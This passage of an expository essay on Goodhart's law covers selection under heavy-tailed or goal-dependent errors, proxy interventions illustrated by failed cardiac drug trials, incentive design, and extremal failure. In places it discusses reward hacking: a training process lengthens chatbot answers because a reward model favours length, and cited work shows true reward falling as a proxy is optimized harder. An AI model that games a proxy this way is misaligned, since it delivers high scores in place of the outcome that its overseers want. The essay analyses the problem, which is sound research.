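Normal errors that are independent of the goal make selection less efficient but never harmful on average. Real errors may not be normal, as when a clerk adds a zero to a rating by mistake, and they may not be independent, as when a badly run charity exaggerates its results more than a good one does. Rare, huge errors can eliminate the entire gain from selection, but they can't push the goal below its unoptimized average unless they depend on the goal.

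### Errors with heavy tails

Suppose that V has a standard normal distribution and that the error X is independent of V, is always at least 1, and exceeds t with probability 1/t². Mild selection works, since the top 17 percent of options, those that score above 3, have an average V of about 0.85. But the average falls to 0.21 in the top 1 percent and 0.02 in the top 0.01 percent.

The gain disappears because a good option has almost no advantage in reaching an extreme score. To score 100, an option with a V of 3 needs an error of 97, and the chance of an error that large is 1 in 9,409. An option with a V of 0 needs an error of 100, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000, so the better option is only 6 percent more likely to pass. With standard normal errors and a threshold of 10, it would be about 170 billion times as likely to pass.

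Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If V and X are independent, the average V of the options that score at least t tends to E[V], the average over all options, under three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, meaning that Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) tends to 2 for two independent draws of the error.
- For some p > 1, tᵖ · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0.

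The second condition is slightly stronger than requiring a heavy tail. It means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them is almost certainly very large by itself. The third condition requires the goal's tail to be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t.

The proof divides the values of V into four ranges. Very low values are rare and would need an even larger error to pass. Moderate values all pass about equally often, because the error's tail is nearly flat over such a short distance. Values partway to t would pass only if the error X were also large, and that combination is much less likely than one huge error. Values near t or above are so much rarer than errors of that size that they add nothing to the average in the limit. The average therefore comes from the moderate values, in their original proportions.

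Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although it removes only the benefit of selection. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an earlier essay on the same theorems, has a short proof that selection with independent errors is never worse than choosing at random. Among options with a given error x, those that pass have V of at least t − x, and keeping only the higher values of V can't lower the average. This is true for every x, so it is true for all the options that pass, whatever the tails look like. Expected net harm is therefore zero however strict the selection, although the shortfall has no limit, and neither does regret if V has no upper limit. Selection that is no worse than random can still give bad results if a random option is itself bad, like a random compound from a chemist's library, which is probably useless or toxic.

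Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n selection for n from 1 to 65,536. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, so most of the variation in scores came from the goal. With normal errors, V kept rising as n grew. With heavy-tailed errors from log-normal or Student's t distributions, V rose and then fell, and in five of six such cases the decline began when n was around 100 or 1,000. With errors from a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, V never rose clearly above zero.

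### How light a tail has to be

The second theorem gives a condition under which selection keeps working. Let V and X again be independent, and suppose that Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0 as t increases, as it does for normal errors. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average V of the options that score above t grows without limit as t increases.

For any level c, an option with V below c can pass only if its error is above t − c, while an option with V above c + 1 can pass with an error just above t − c − 1. When t is large, errors above t − c are vanishingly rare compared with errors above t − c − 1, so almost every option that passes has a V of at least c, however high c is.

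A tail can be light by the usual definition and still fail this condition. If the errors are exponential with a mean of 1, the ratio stays at 0.37 for every t, and each extra unit of V makes an option e (about 2.7) times as likely to pass. If V is standard normal, this shifts its distribution among the options that pass up by 1, so their average V levels off at 1. The best available V keeps rising as the search grows, so regret has no limit.

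The goal may also have a heavy tail, as the effects of charities or inventions plausibly do. Then the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. Suppose that the chance of exceeding t falls as 1/tᵃ for the goal and as 1/tᵇ for the error. The calculations of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who assume that both variances are finite, give these limits:

| Tails | Average V of the options that score above t |
|---|---|
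| a < b | Grows in proportion to t |
| b < a < b + 1 | Grows without limit, but only as t¹⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾ |
| a > b + 1 | Returns to its unoptimized mean |

The last row matches the third condition of the first theorem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers becomes negative whenever a > b, but the step in their proof that determines the sign requires a > b + 1. In the middle row, the correlation stays positive and more selection still helps.

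### A rare glitch among a million candidates

These theorems describe the limit of ever-stronger selection, which nobody reaches in practice. Suppose there are a million candidates with a standard normal V. The proxy measures V perfectly for all but 1,000 randomly chosen candidates, whose scores are 1,000 points too high because of a glitch.

| Candidates selected | Share with the glitch | Average V |
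|---|---|---|
| Top 5% (50,000) | 2% | 2.03 |
| Top 1% (10,000) | 10% | 2.43 |
| Top 0.2% (2,000) | 50% | 1.68 |
| Top 0.1% (1,000) | 100% | 0 |
| Top 0.01% (100) | 100% | 1.75 |
| Top scorer | 100% | 3.24 |

Selecting the top 0.1 percent gains nothing, because that group is all the glitched candidates, good and bad. Stricter selection works again because the glitched candidates all have the same bonus, so their scores rank them by V. The top scorer is still worse than the best candidate in the pool, whose V would be about 4.86.

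The error in this example never exceeds 1,000, so it has no heavy tail. In an unlimited pool, anyone who scored above t would have a V of at least t − 1,000, so V would grow without limit as t rose. This guarantee doesn't help someone who selects the top 0.1 percent. A heavy-tailed error is like an endless series of glitches, each rarer and larger than the last. Stricter selection then keeps finding candidates with larger glitches instead of higher V, so V never recovers.

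Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that any real language-model scorer has bounded errors, because the model can receive only finitely many texts. They count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range. In practice, the error's shape matters only over the range that selection will reach.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar rise, fall and second rise numerically, for a goal between 0 and 1 with log-normal error, though they warn that their computations may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, V must eventually return to its mean by the first theorem of Kwa and colleagues, because log-normal errors are subexponential.

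### How selective a correlation lets you be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. It is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent for a correlation of 0.99. Lowering it to 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

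The rule comes from their case of a goal value V spread evenly between 0 and 1 with independent power-law error. There the correlation between V and score turns negative among top scorers, because the larger the error needed to reach the cutoff, the further it tends to overshoot. Suppose the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x²·⁵, and consider only options that score at least 10. Options with a V of 0 needed an error of at least 10, and they score about 16.7 on average. Options with a V of 1 needed an error of only 9 and score 16 on average, so the worse options have the higher average score.

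This is a rough guide to when to stop, but net harm doesn't begin at that point. For small errors, V is close to its maximum at about the fraction the rule recommends, and further selection loses the gain. The rule doesn't carry over to other distributions. With normal goals and errors, a correlation of 0.9 supports selection of any strictness. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with two power laws, the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, so the rule would recommend stopping at the top 0.4 percent, but V keeps rising until about the top one in four million. The correlation across all options doesn't determine how far selection can safely go, because options with extreme scores contribute little to it.

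### When the error depends on the goal

Kwa and colleagues think that independence is a strong assumption that fails in practice. They also show that an intuitive way to weaken it doesn't work. In their counterexample, V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every V and its errors are light-tailed, yet V no longer grows without limit as selection on the proxy strengthens.

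As selection gets stricter, average V approaches 1, not 0 as claimed. An option with a V of 1 needs a smaller error to reach a given score than an option with a V of 0, and for large scores this makes it far more likely to pass. The selected options therefore concentrate near V = 1. Average V is about 0.74 among options that score above 1, 0.34 above 3 and 0.57 above 10, and it then slowly approaches 1. The error's dependence on V therefore limits the gain but does no net harm. If the same error applied at every V, the options that score above 10 would have an average V of about 2.1, and stricter selection would raise that figure without limit. Removing the errors from the best options makes the result worse because mediocre options with large errors then outscore them.

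Selection can do net harm if bad options have larger errors than good ones. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a case in which the errors average zero at every V and selection still drives V toward minus infinity. Suppose an option with a positive V has no error, while one with V = −v has an error of plus or minus e^(v²), with equal chances. The worst options then have both the lowest and the highest scores. If V is standard normal, options that score above 10 have an average V of about −2, and those that score above a million have an average of about −4. According to the essay, a similar construction works for any goal with a finite mean and no lower limit.

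El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that such harm is possible even if every option has the same error variance. In their "infinite" case, V is never positive and −V has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every V, but their tails are heavier for worse options. The chance of an error above x falls as 1/x⁴ when V is 0, and the exponent decreases toward 3 as V goes to minus infinity. Extreme scores therefore come increasingly from worse options, and average V falls without limit as the score rises. This happens however small the error variance is, so even a correlation of 0.99995 between the score and V doesn't prevent it in the limit. But V falls so slowly that no feasible selection would cause much net harm. By a rough calculation, if the error and the goal have equal variance, the top one in 50 billion options have an average V of about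 −2.3, compared with −1 for a random option.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommender system shows a much faster loss. The user's taste drifts toward whatever the system recommends, and the proxy is a test that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, the user's actual satisfaction. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539 on the goal. Selecting by the proxy therefore lost about 98 percent of the attainable satisfaction.

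### Two forms of dependence

Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two cases of dependence exactly. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with means of zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. Their setup defines the goal as the proxy plus the error, but this is evidently a slip, since their results use U = V + X. For large thresholds t,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The coefficient is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U, the usual slope for predicting one normal variable from another. When c = 0, it equals the λ of the independent case. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume the goal varies more than the error (a > b), which guarantees a positive coefficient. The case is then benign, as with independent normal errors.

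Without that assumption, V can fall without limit. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the coefficient is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers the expected V by a quarter of a point. Normal tails therefore don't prevent unbounded net harm when the error depends on the goal. But the harm would be easy to detect by checking the proxy on ordinary cases, because the coefficient is negative only if proxy and goal are negatively correlated over all options.

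This warning is less plain in their second case. V is exponential with a mean of 1, and options with low V tend to have larger errors. In one version, the chance that an option's error exceeds x is e^(−V(x² − 1)) for any x above 1, which averages out to 1/x² over all options. If errors with that distribution were independent of V, the average V of the selected options would return to 1 as selection became stricter. Because the errors depend on V, that average instead falls toward 0, the minimum, and net harm approaches 1. About one option in 400 scores above 20, and those options have an average V of about 0.0025.

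In this family of cases, a lighter tail in the error doesn't make a given amount of selection more harmful. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's formulas, when someone selects a small fraction of the options, the average V is approximately equal to that fraction, whatever the tail. Selecting the top 1 percent by proxy value, for example, leaves an average V of about 0.01. Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasize that V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, which is true at a given threshold, but a lighter tail also means that fewer options reach that threshold.

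### What rules out net harm

When errors are independent of the goal, selection therefore never does net harm on average, even if the errors have infinite variance. The tails determine whether the gains from selection continue, level off or disappear. Garrabrant's claim that regressional failure is benign needs only independence if "benign" means that selection does no net harm on average, but it also needs the assumption about the tails if "benign" means that more selection keeps helping.

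*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses these tail results to argue that a strong Goodhart effect is "plausibly" the default under strong optimization, and that the goal can then decrease without bound. The results don't support that conclusion on their own. The paper uses "strong" to mean a negative correlation, and when errors are independent, the goal can lose no more than the gains already made. It can decrease without bound only if worse options have larger errors or heavier tails. Some other kinds of dependence do no harm, such as the one that leaves V at 1. The theorems don't establish which kind is typical of real proxies.

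A limit on the size of the errors can replace independence. If every error lies within a range of width R, the top scorer's V is at most R below the best available V, because the errors can't offset a larger gap. Regret and expected net harm are therefore at most R, whatever the tails and however the error depends on the goal. In the example of the million candidates, this limit is 1,000 points. The limit is useful only if R is small compared with the differences in V that matter, and the errors must stay within the range for every option the search can reach.

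## Intervening on a proxy that is only correlated with the goal

Selection picks among existing options, whereas an intervention creates new ones, and a correlation among the old options is weak evidence about the new ones. Some interventions on a proxy only waste effort, while others have killed people. The outcome depends mainly on whether the action that raises the proxy also affects the goal in some other way.

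### Observing a number and setting it

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first changes the second. The proxy U and the goal V may be correlated because U causes V (U → V), because V causes U (V → U), or because a shared cause C affects both (U ← C → V). All three can produce the same scatter plot, so the plot can't show which one holds.

A proxy U can correlate with a goal V because V causes U (V → U), because a common cause drives both (U ← C → V), or because U causes V (U → V). When someone sets U directly, its value is no longer evidence about its usual causes, so the arrows pointing into U can be erased from the diagram. In the first two cases, nothing then connects U to V. For example, low air pressure causes both rain and a low barometer reading, but turning the needle back by hand won't stop the rain. In the third case, the arrow points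 out of U and remains, so raising the proxy does change the goal.

In the earlier example with two standard normal variables, an option that happens to score 10 has an expected V of 5. If someone instead sets a random option's score to 10, that option's expected V is 0. Statisticians write the first expectation as E[V | U = 10] and the second as E[V | do(U = 10)].

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three cases, which differ in where the intervention occurs in the diagram. Z is an intermediate link between the goal and the proxy.

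| Case | Diagram | What someone sets | Direct result for V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | U ← C → V | C | V changes along with C |
| Intermediary | V → Z → U | Z | None |
| Metric manipulation | Any | U | None, unless U causes V |

Acting on a cause shared by the proxy and the goal can improve the goal even when it weakens their correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two correlated tests and a teacher who trains general test-taking skill. Results on both tests improve, but they correlate less than before because skill now explains less of the difference between pupils. Suppose that the skill C and the separate errors in the proxy U and the goal V each have a variance of 1, which gives U and V a correlation of 0.5. If the teacher raises C from an average of 0 to exactly 3 for everyone, the average V rises to 3, which is higher than the 2.29 expected from picking the top scorer on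 U among 1,000 pupils before the training. The correlation drops to zero, so U becomes useless for selection.

In the intermediary case, someone acts on a step between the goal and the metric, sometimes dishonestly. What pupils know determines the answers they write, and the answers determine their scores. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her pupils answers to statewide tests of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. She acted on the answers, so the scores went up but the pupils knew no more than before. A teacher who changes the recorded grades acts on the metric itself. A training process that lengthens a chatbot's answers because the reward model scores long ones higher does roughly the same.

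A regulator who has the wrong causal diagram can still avoid causal failure if he only selects rather than intervening. Manheim and Garrabrant work through several such mistakes. For instance, if he overlooks an intermediate link, he also overlooks the noise it adds, so regression to the mean is worse than he expects.

Breaking the link between the proxy U and the goal V doesn't by itself lower V, though someone who relies on U afterward will choose badly because it no longer provides information about V. Intervening on U lowers V only if the action also affects V directly or uses up time and money that would otherwise have served V.

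### Wasted hours and harmful ones

Suppose a worker divides ten hours between real work, w, and gaming, g. The proxy is U = w + 3g, so an hour of gaming raises it three times as much as an hour of work. A worker who maximizes U spends all ten hours gaming and scores 30.

If gaming is useless but harmless, then V = w, and V ends at 0 when it could have been 10. Regret is 10 and can't be larger, because the worker had only ten hours in which to work. Net harm depends on what he did before anyone rewarded the proxy. It is 10 if he used to work all ten hours and 0 if he used to do nothing.

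Now suppose that gaming does damage, so that V = w − 0.5g². The same ten hours of gaming give a V of −50. Regret is 60, and the net harm is 50 compared with a worker who did nothing. The first hour of gaming does 0.5 points of damage and the tenth does 9.5. If the worker splits the ten hours between gaming and real work, V falls below zero once he games for more than about 3.6 hours.

The two versions diverge further as the worker gets more hours:

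| Hours available | Proxy U | V if gaming is harmless | V if gaming does damage | Best possible V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0 | −50 | 10 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | −200 | 20 |
| 100 | 300 | 0 | −5,000 | 100 |

With harmless gaming, regret grows with the hours available, but net harm never exceeds the value of the work that people used to do. Net harm has no limit when the gaming is damaging. The square in the formula makes the damage grow quickly, but net harm would still be unlimited if each hour of gaming lowered V by a constant one point.

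Past data may not show which version applies. Suppose that before anyone rewarded U, every worker gamed for one hour and did varying amounts of real work. Then U is w + 3, while V is w in the harmless version and w − 0.5 in the damaging one. The correlation between proxy and goal is exactly 1 in both versions.

"Gaming" a measure can do harm without being dishonest. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, cite Virginia Eubanks on risk scores in child welfare. If a score counts a family's past use of food stamps and public housing, families may avoid that help for fear of looking dangerous. Avoiding it lowers their measured risk but may leave their children worse off.

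### Drugs that improved the measurement

Medicine has unusually good evidence on this question because a randomized trial can measure a proxy and the goal in the same patients. Medical researchers call the proxy a surrogate endpoint, and they use one because it is faster or cheaper to measure than survival.

HDL cholesterol was a promising surrogate, since people with more of it tend to have fewer heart attacks. Several companies developed drugs that raise it by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. The dal-OUTCOMES trial tested one of these drugs, dalcetrapib, against a placebo in stable patients who had recently had an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a similar emergency). HDL rose by 31 to 40 percent with the drug and 4 to 11 percent with the placebo. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular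 Events* reports a hazard ratio of 1.04 for the trial's main outcome (95 percent interval 0.93 to 1.16), where 1 means no effect. The investigators stopped the trial for futility after a median follow-up of 31 months. Another CETP drug, evacetrapib, more than doubled HDL, but its hazard ratio was 1.01.

The drug torcetrapib improved two surrogates for cardiovascular health but harmed patients. The ILLUMINATE trial randomly assigned 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk, all taking a statin, to add either torcetrapib or a placebo. After a year, HDL had risen 72 percent in the torcetrapib group and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen 25 percent. But the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25 percent higher than with the placebo, and the death rate was 58 percent higher.

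The investigators expected higher blood pressure to explain part of this, as the drug raised it by 5.4 mm Hg. But according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose systolic pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. The review *Obicetrapib* reports that researchers later traced several effects, including a rise in the salt-regulating hormone aldosterone, to the structure of the torcetrapib molecule, and that later CETP drugs don't have these effects. This fits a diagram with an extra arrow from the drug to the patient's health that bypasses HDL, though it doesn't show which effect killed people.

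The CAST trial tested drugs against irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Such heartbeats are associated with cardiac death, so suppressing them was a proxy for preventing it. The investigators randomized only patients in whom one of the drugs could suppress the irregular beats. NEJM Clinician (1991) summarizes the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients on the drugs died from it, compared with 16 on placebo.

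Dalcetrapib resembles harmless gaming, at least within the trial's margin of error, while torcetrapib and the CAST drugs resemble the damaging kind. These trials show that intervening on a proxy can do net harm, but not that the harm grows without limit as the intervention gets larger, because they compared a drug with a placebo rather than testing ever larger doses. Death also limits the harm to a single patient, although the total harm still grows with the number of people treated.

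Statisticians call it the "surrogate paradox" when a treatment improves a surrogate, the surrogate goes with better outcomes, and the treatment nevertheless makes outcomes worse. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* repeats three questions from Tyler VanderWeele for judging the danger:

- Might the treatment harm the true outcome directly, without acting through the surrogate?
- Might the association between surrogate and outcome be due to confounding, meaning a shared cause?
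- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate matters?

The last possibility is easy to miss because it can cause harm even where the proxy causes the goal. Suppose a drug raises the proxy U by 3 in half the patients, for whom the goal V doesn't depend on U. In the other half, V moves one for one with U, and the drug lowers U by 1. On average, U rises by 1 and V falls by 0.5. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes the ideal case as one in which the treatment's entire effect on survival passes through the surrogate. In this example, the drug's entire effect on V passes through U, but the average change in U is still misleading.

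Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, use several past trials of the same treatment and surrogate to estimate the risk of harm. Their model treats the effects on surrogate and outcome as jointly normal across trials. Suppose the past trials predict that the outcome improves by half as much as the surrogate, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that the treatment does harm is then 16 percent for a surrogate gain of 1 and 2 percent for a gain of 2. So a bigger improvement in the proxy makes harm less likely in this model, whereas in the ten-hour model it means more gaming and more damage. The method is reasonable for a treatment with a track record, but it would be risky for a new drug or a much stronger version of an old one.

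### Effort that a bonus diverts

Holmstrom and Milgrom asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward some of the work. They argued that most jobs include tasks nobody can measure well, and that a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. Critics of test-based pay for teachers similarly argued that it draws effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

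In their simplest model, a building contractor divides his attention between a measurable task, such as finishing on time, and unmeasurable ones, such as courtesy and care over details. An hour is equally tiring whichever task he spends it on, and he is willing to do some amount of work without a bonus. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if he completely neglects the unmeasurable tasks.

With a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows the homeowner's wishes and does some of each task. If the homeowner offers even a small bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns more for each hour he moves to that task, without making his work any harder, so he moves all of his hours and the job becomes worthless. Penalizing punctuality is no better, because he then neglects that task and works less overall. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the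 contractor doesn't mind risk.

This all-or-nothing result depends on the assumption that the tasks are perfect substitutes for the worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for the general case. If the contractor is doing some of both tasks and the measurement is exact, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

B₁ − d·B₂

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured effort, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured effort, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. In a school where an hour of drilling for a test is worth 2 and an hour of teaching pupils to think is worth 3, the bonus should be 0.5 if each hour of drill displaces half an hour of that teaching. If it displaces 0.9 hours, the formula gives −0.7, so the school should discourage drill even though drill is useful in itself. If the two tasks support each other,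 d is negative and the bonus should exceed 2.

Diverted effort leaves the homeowner worse off here than if he had offered no bonus. But he can lose no more than the value that the contractor would have produced for a fixed wage, because a neglected job is worth zero in the model. The loss can be larger if the goal includes the worker's own welfare. Suppose that working h hours beyond the willing level gives him a disutility of h²/2, and the bonus is b per hour. He will work b extra hours, with a disutility of b²/2. The wasted effort is worth half a point at a bonus of 1 and 50 points at a bonus of 10.

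The fast-food business fits the theory fairly well. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees of chains such as McDonald's kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profit. A franchisee owns the restaurant's future value, so he has a reason not to sacrifice it for this month's sales. A manager has less reason to protect that value, and a strong sales bonus might lead him to neglect it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks can't draw effort away from the rest.

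### Scores that make real work worthwhile

People who respond to a score don't always game it. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when an evaluator who sees only the scores can get people to do the real work. In their classroom example, a student divides a fixed amount of time among studying, cheating on a test and copying homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each.

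Gaming is the quickest way to raise either mark, but studying raises both at once. Matching the effect of an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying. If marks rise in proportion to effort and the teacher weights the two pieces of work equally, an hour of studying raises the final grade by 2, while an hour of either kind of gaming raises it by 1.5. Studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for between one-third and two-thirds of the grade, but if the test counts for everything, the student does better by cheating.

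The general condition depends on a quantity called substitutability, κ. It is the least amount of effort, spread over any activities, that can match what one unit of the desired activity does for every measured feature. If κ is below 1, no rule that rewards higher features will get someone who maximizes their score to put any effort into the desired activity. If κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the features will make people put all their effort into it. So if no weighted sum works, no other formula based on the same features will work either, unless it sometimes penalizes higher features. In the classroom, raising the effect of cheating and copying on the features from 3 to 5 lowers κ to 0.8, and the teacher can no longer induce studying.

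The ten-hour worker has a κ of one-third for real work because twenty minutes of gaming raise U, the only available measure, as much as an hour of real work does. No rule that scores U alone and rewards higher values can fix this, but adding a second measure can. Suppose an hour of real work raises the second measure by 1 and gaming doesn't raise it. If the employer gives it more than twice the weight of U, the worker spends all ten hours on real work, and V is 10 instead of −50. This can also work if gaming raises the second measure, as long as an hour of gaming raises it less than an hour of real work does. If an hour of gaming raises it by 0.5, the employer needs to give it more than four times the weight of U.

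These results assume that the evaluator knows how effort turns into scores and that the people she evaluates respond optimally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by studying people who may not fully understand the scoring rule or the causal graph behind it. A student who wrongly believes that cheating is worthwhile may cheat even under a well-designed grading scheme. The calculations above require only that effort goes where it raises the score fastest, not that people knowingly game the metric for their own goals, though some do.

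### What keeps the loss finite

Intervening on a proxy can lower the goal by displacing useful activity or causing harmful side effects. The loss from displacement can't exceed the value of the displaced activity, so it is finite whenever people were producing finite value before the intervention. The harm from side effects has no such automatic limit.

Side effects are zero if the action changes only the metric and nobody acts on the result. Altered grades that nobody uses do no more harm than selecting on pure noise, but if a medical school admits students based on those grades, the alteration can affect patients' health. Side effects may also level off. If g hours of gaming did damage of 5(1 − e^(−g)) instead of 0.5g², the damage would never exceed 5, however many hours the worker had. If no hour can do more than L points of damage, limiting the intervention to g hours limits the damage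 to L·g. The loss is also bounded if the goal has a worst possible value.

In the drug trials, the harm was limited because people were measuring the goal itself. The sponsors of ILLUMINATE planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but NEJM Clinician reports that the trial ended after a median of 550 days because too many patients in the torcetrapib group were dying. The CAST investigators had likewise stopped giving encainide and flecainide by 1989. Anyone who looked only at HDL levels or heart rhythms would have seen a success and continued.

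Testing an intervention on a small scale while measuring V can reveal a harmful side effect that no amount of earlier data contained, but it is less reliable for predicting how large the effect will become. In the ten-hour model, an employer who tested one hour of gaming would find that it did half a point of damage. If she assumed that damage grows in proportion to hours, she would expect ten hours to do 5 points of damage, but they do 50.

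## Leaving the range where the proxy was checked

The employer who tested one hour of gaming and predicted the damage from ten went wrong by extrapolating linearly. Someone who only selects among options can make the same mistake, because strong selection finds options unlike any on which the proxy was checked. The damage from this extremal failure has no typical size, because two goals that look alike in the checked range can differ by any amount outside it. The loss depends on the goal's values outside that range and on how far the options extend.

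### A model too simple, or a new regime

Extremal failure can come from model insufficiency or a change of regime. Manheim and Garrabrant's machine-learning example of model insufficiency is a low-degree polynomial fit to ordinary data, where the higher-order terms are too small to notice. A missing term of 0.001u³ changes the prediction by 0.001 at u = 1 and by 1,000 at u = 100.

Wind speed undergoes a regime change because it depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. More precise data from the checked range could in principle reveal a missing polynomial term, but no amount of data from below the threshold where a regime changes can show what happens above it.

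Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of a regime change has a constant error on each side of a threshold. If the error is 0 up to a score of 10 and 50 above it, V drops from 10 to −40 at the threshold. V then rises with the score again and passes its old peak at a score of 60. So a sudden break can cause a large loss that doesn't grow as the score rises further.

### A goal that peaks and then falls

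Suppose V = u − u²/20, where u is the proxy score, and someone has checked the proxy only for scores between 0 and 2. In that range, V stays within 0.05 of the line 0.9u. If the checked scores are evenly spaced, their correlation with V is 0.9996. But V peaks at 5 when u = 10, returns to 0 at u = 20 and is −40 at u = 40.

The data fit another curve almost equally well. If V = 10(1 − e^(−u/10)), it differs from the first curve by at most 0.013 in the checked range, but it never falls:

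| Proxy u | Straight line 0.9u | V = u − u²/20 | V = 10(1 − e^(−u/10)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 6.32 |
| 20 | 18 | 0 | 8.65 |
| 40 | 36 | −40 | 9.82 |

On the first curve, maximizing the proxy starts to do net harm at a score of about 19, where V falls below its average in the checked range, and the harm then grows without limit. On the second, maximizing the proxy is the right policy at any level of pressure. One fairly accurate measurement of V at u = 10 would distinguish the two curves better than dozens of equally accurate ones at u = 2.

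How much selection it takes to do harm depends on how rare high scores are. Suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that 86 percent of options lie in the checked range and the average V is 0.9. On the first curve, the top scorer of 1,000 options has an expected V of 4.6, the top scorer of a million has 4.0, and the top scorer of a billion has −1.5. An optimizer that can build new options doesn't have to search for rare ones and might reach u = 40 directly.

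### An edge that stops the fall

Garrabrant's own mathematical example of extremal failure has a much milder ending. U and V are correlated normal variables with means of zero, but options exist only inside a ball around the average, which in two dimensions is a disk. For a correlation of 0.8, standard deviations of 1 and a disk of radius 5, the average V at each score is:

| Proxy U | Average V without the cutoff | Average V with the cutoff |
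|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 2.59 |
| 4.5 | 3.60 | 1.98 |
| 4.9 | 3.92 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0 |

Selection works well until it gets near the edge of the disk, which is too narrow there to contain options with both a very high U and a high V. At the rightmost point, V is 0, the same as the average for a random option, so the most extreme selection loses all the gains but does no net harm. Finding an option that scores above 4.5 would also require searching through more than 100 million options.

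The edge makes the loss finite, but the final value of V depends on where the edge lies. If the rightmost point of the disk had a V of −3, extreme selection would end at −3. An edge would also limit the loss in the quadratic example. V would end at 4.8 if the highest possible score were 12, and at −40 if it were 40. Extremal losses are therefore unbounded only if V keeps falling as the score rises and scores have no upper limit.

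*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that optimizing a proxy harder doesn't always hurt the goal. It recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressure that people will apply to it.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that the damage can begin early or late, depending on which outputs the proxy overrates. It compares two proxies in a system with five possible outputs, and each proxy's largest overestimate is 0.9. The first proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at the start. As optimization increases, the true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The second proxy makes its largest error on an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start, so only the first proxy looks safe under weak optimization.

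A proxy can pass a check on nearly every option and still fail in this way. Cross and colleagues prove that for any continuous goal on a bounded, continuous space of outcomes, and any such check short of perfection, some proxy passes the check and still leads to the worst outcome. They take a close copy of the goal and add a spike at the worst outcome, thin enough that a random check will almost certainly miss it. As in their railway example, the loss can't exceed 1. They consider the spiked proxy unnatural and make no claim about how often training would produce one.

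### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify a more natural way for a proxy to push the world to extremes. Their proxy counts some of the things people value and omits others that compete for the same resources. They assume the following:

- A state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible value.
- The goal V is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
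- A state is feasible only if its total cost stays within a limit, and the cost is also continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, but it omits at least one.
- Nobody changes the proxy while the optimizer is running.
- The optimizer moves through feasible states by any path and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.
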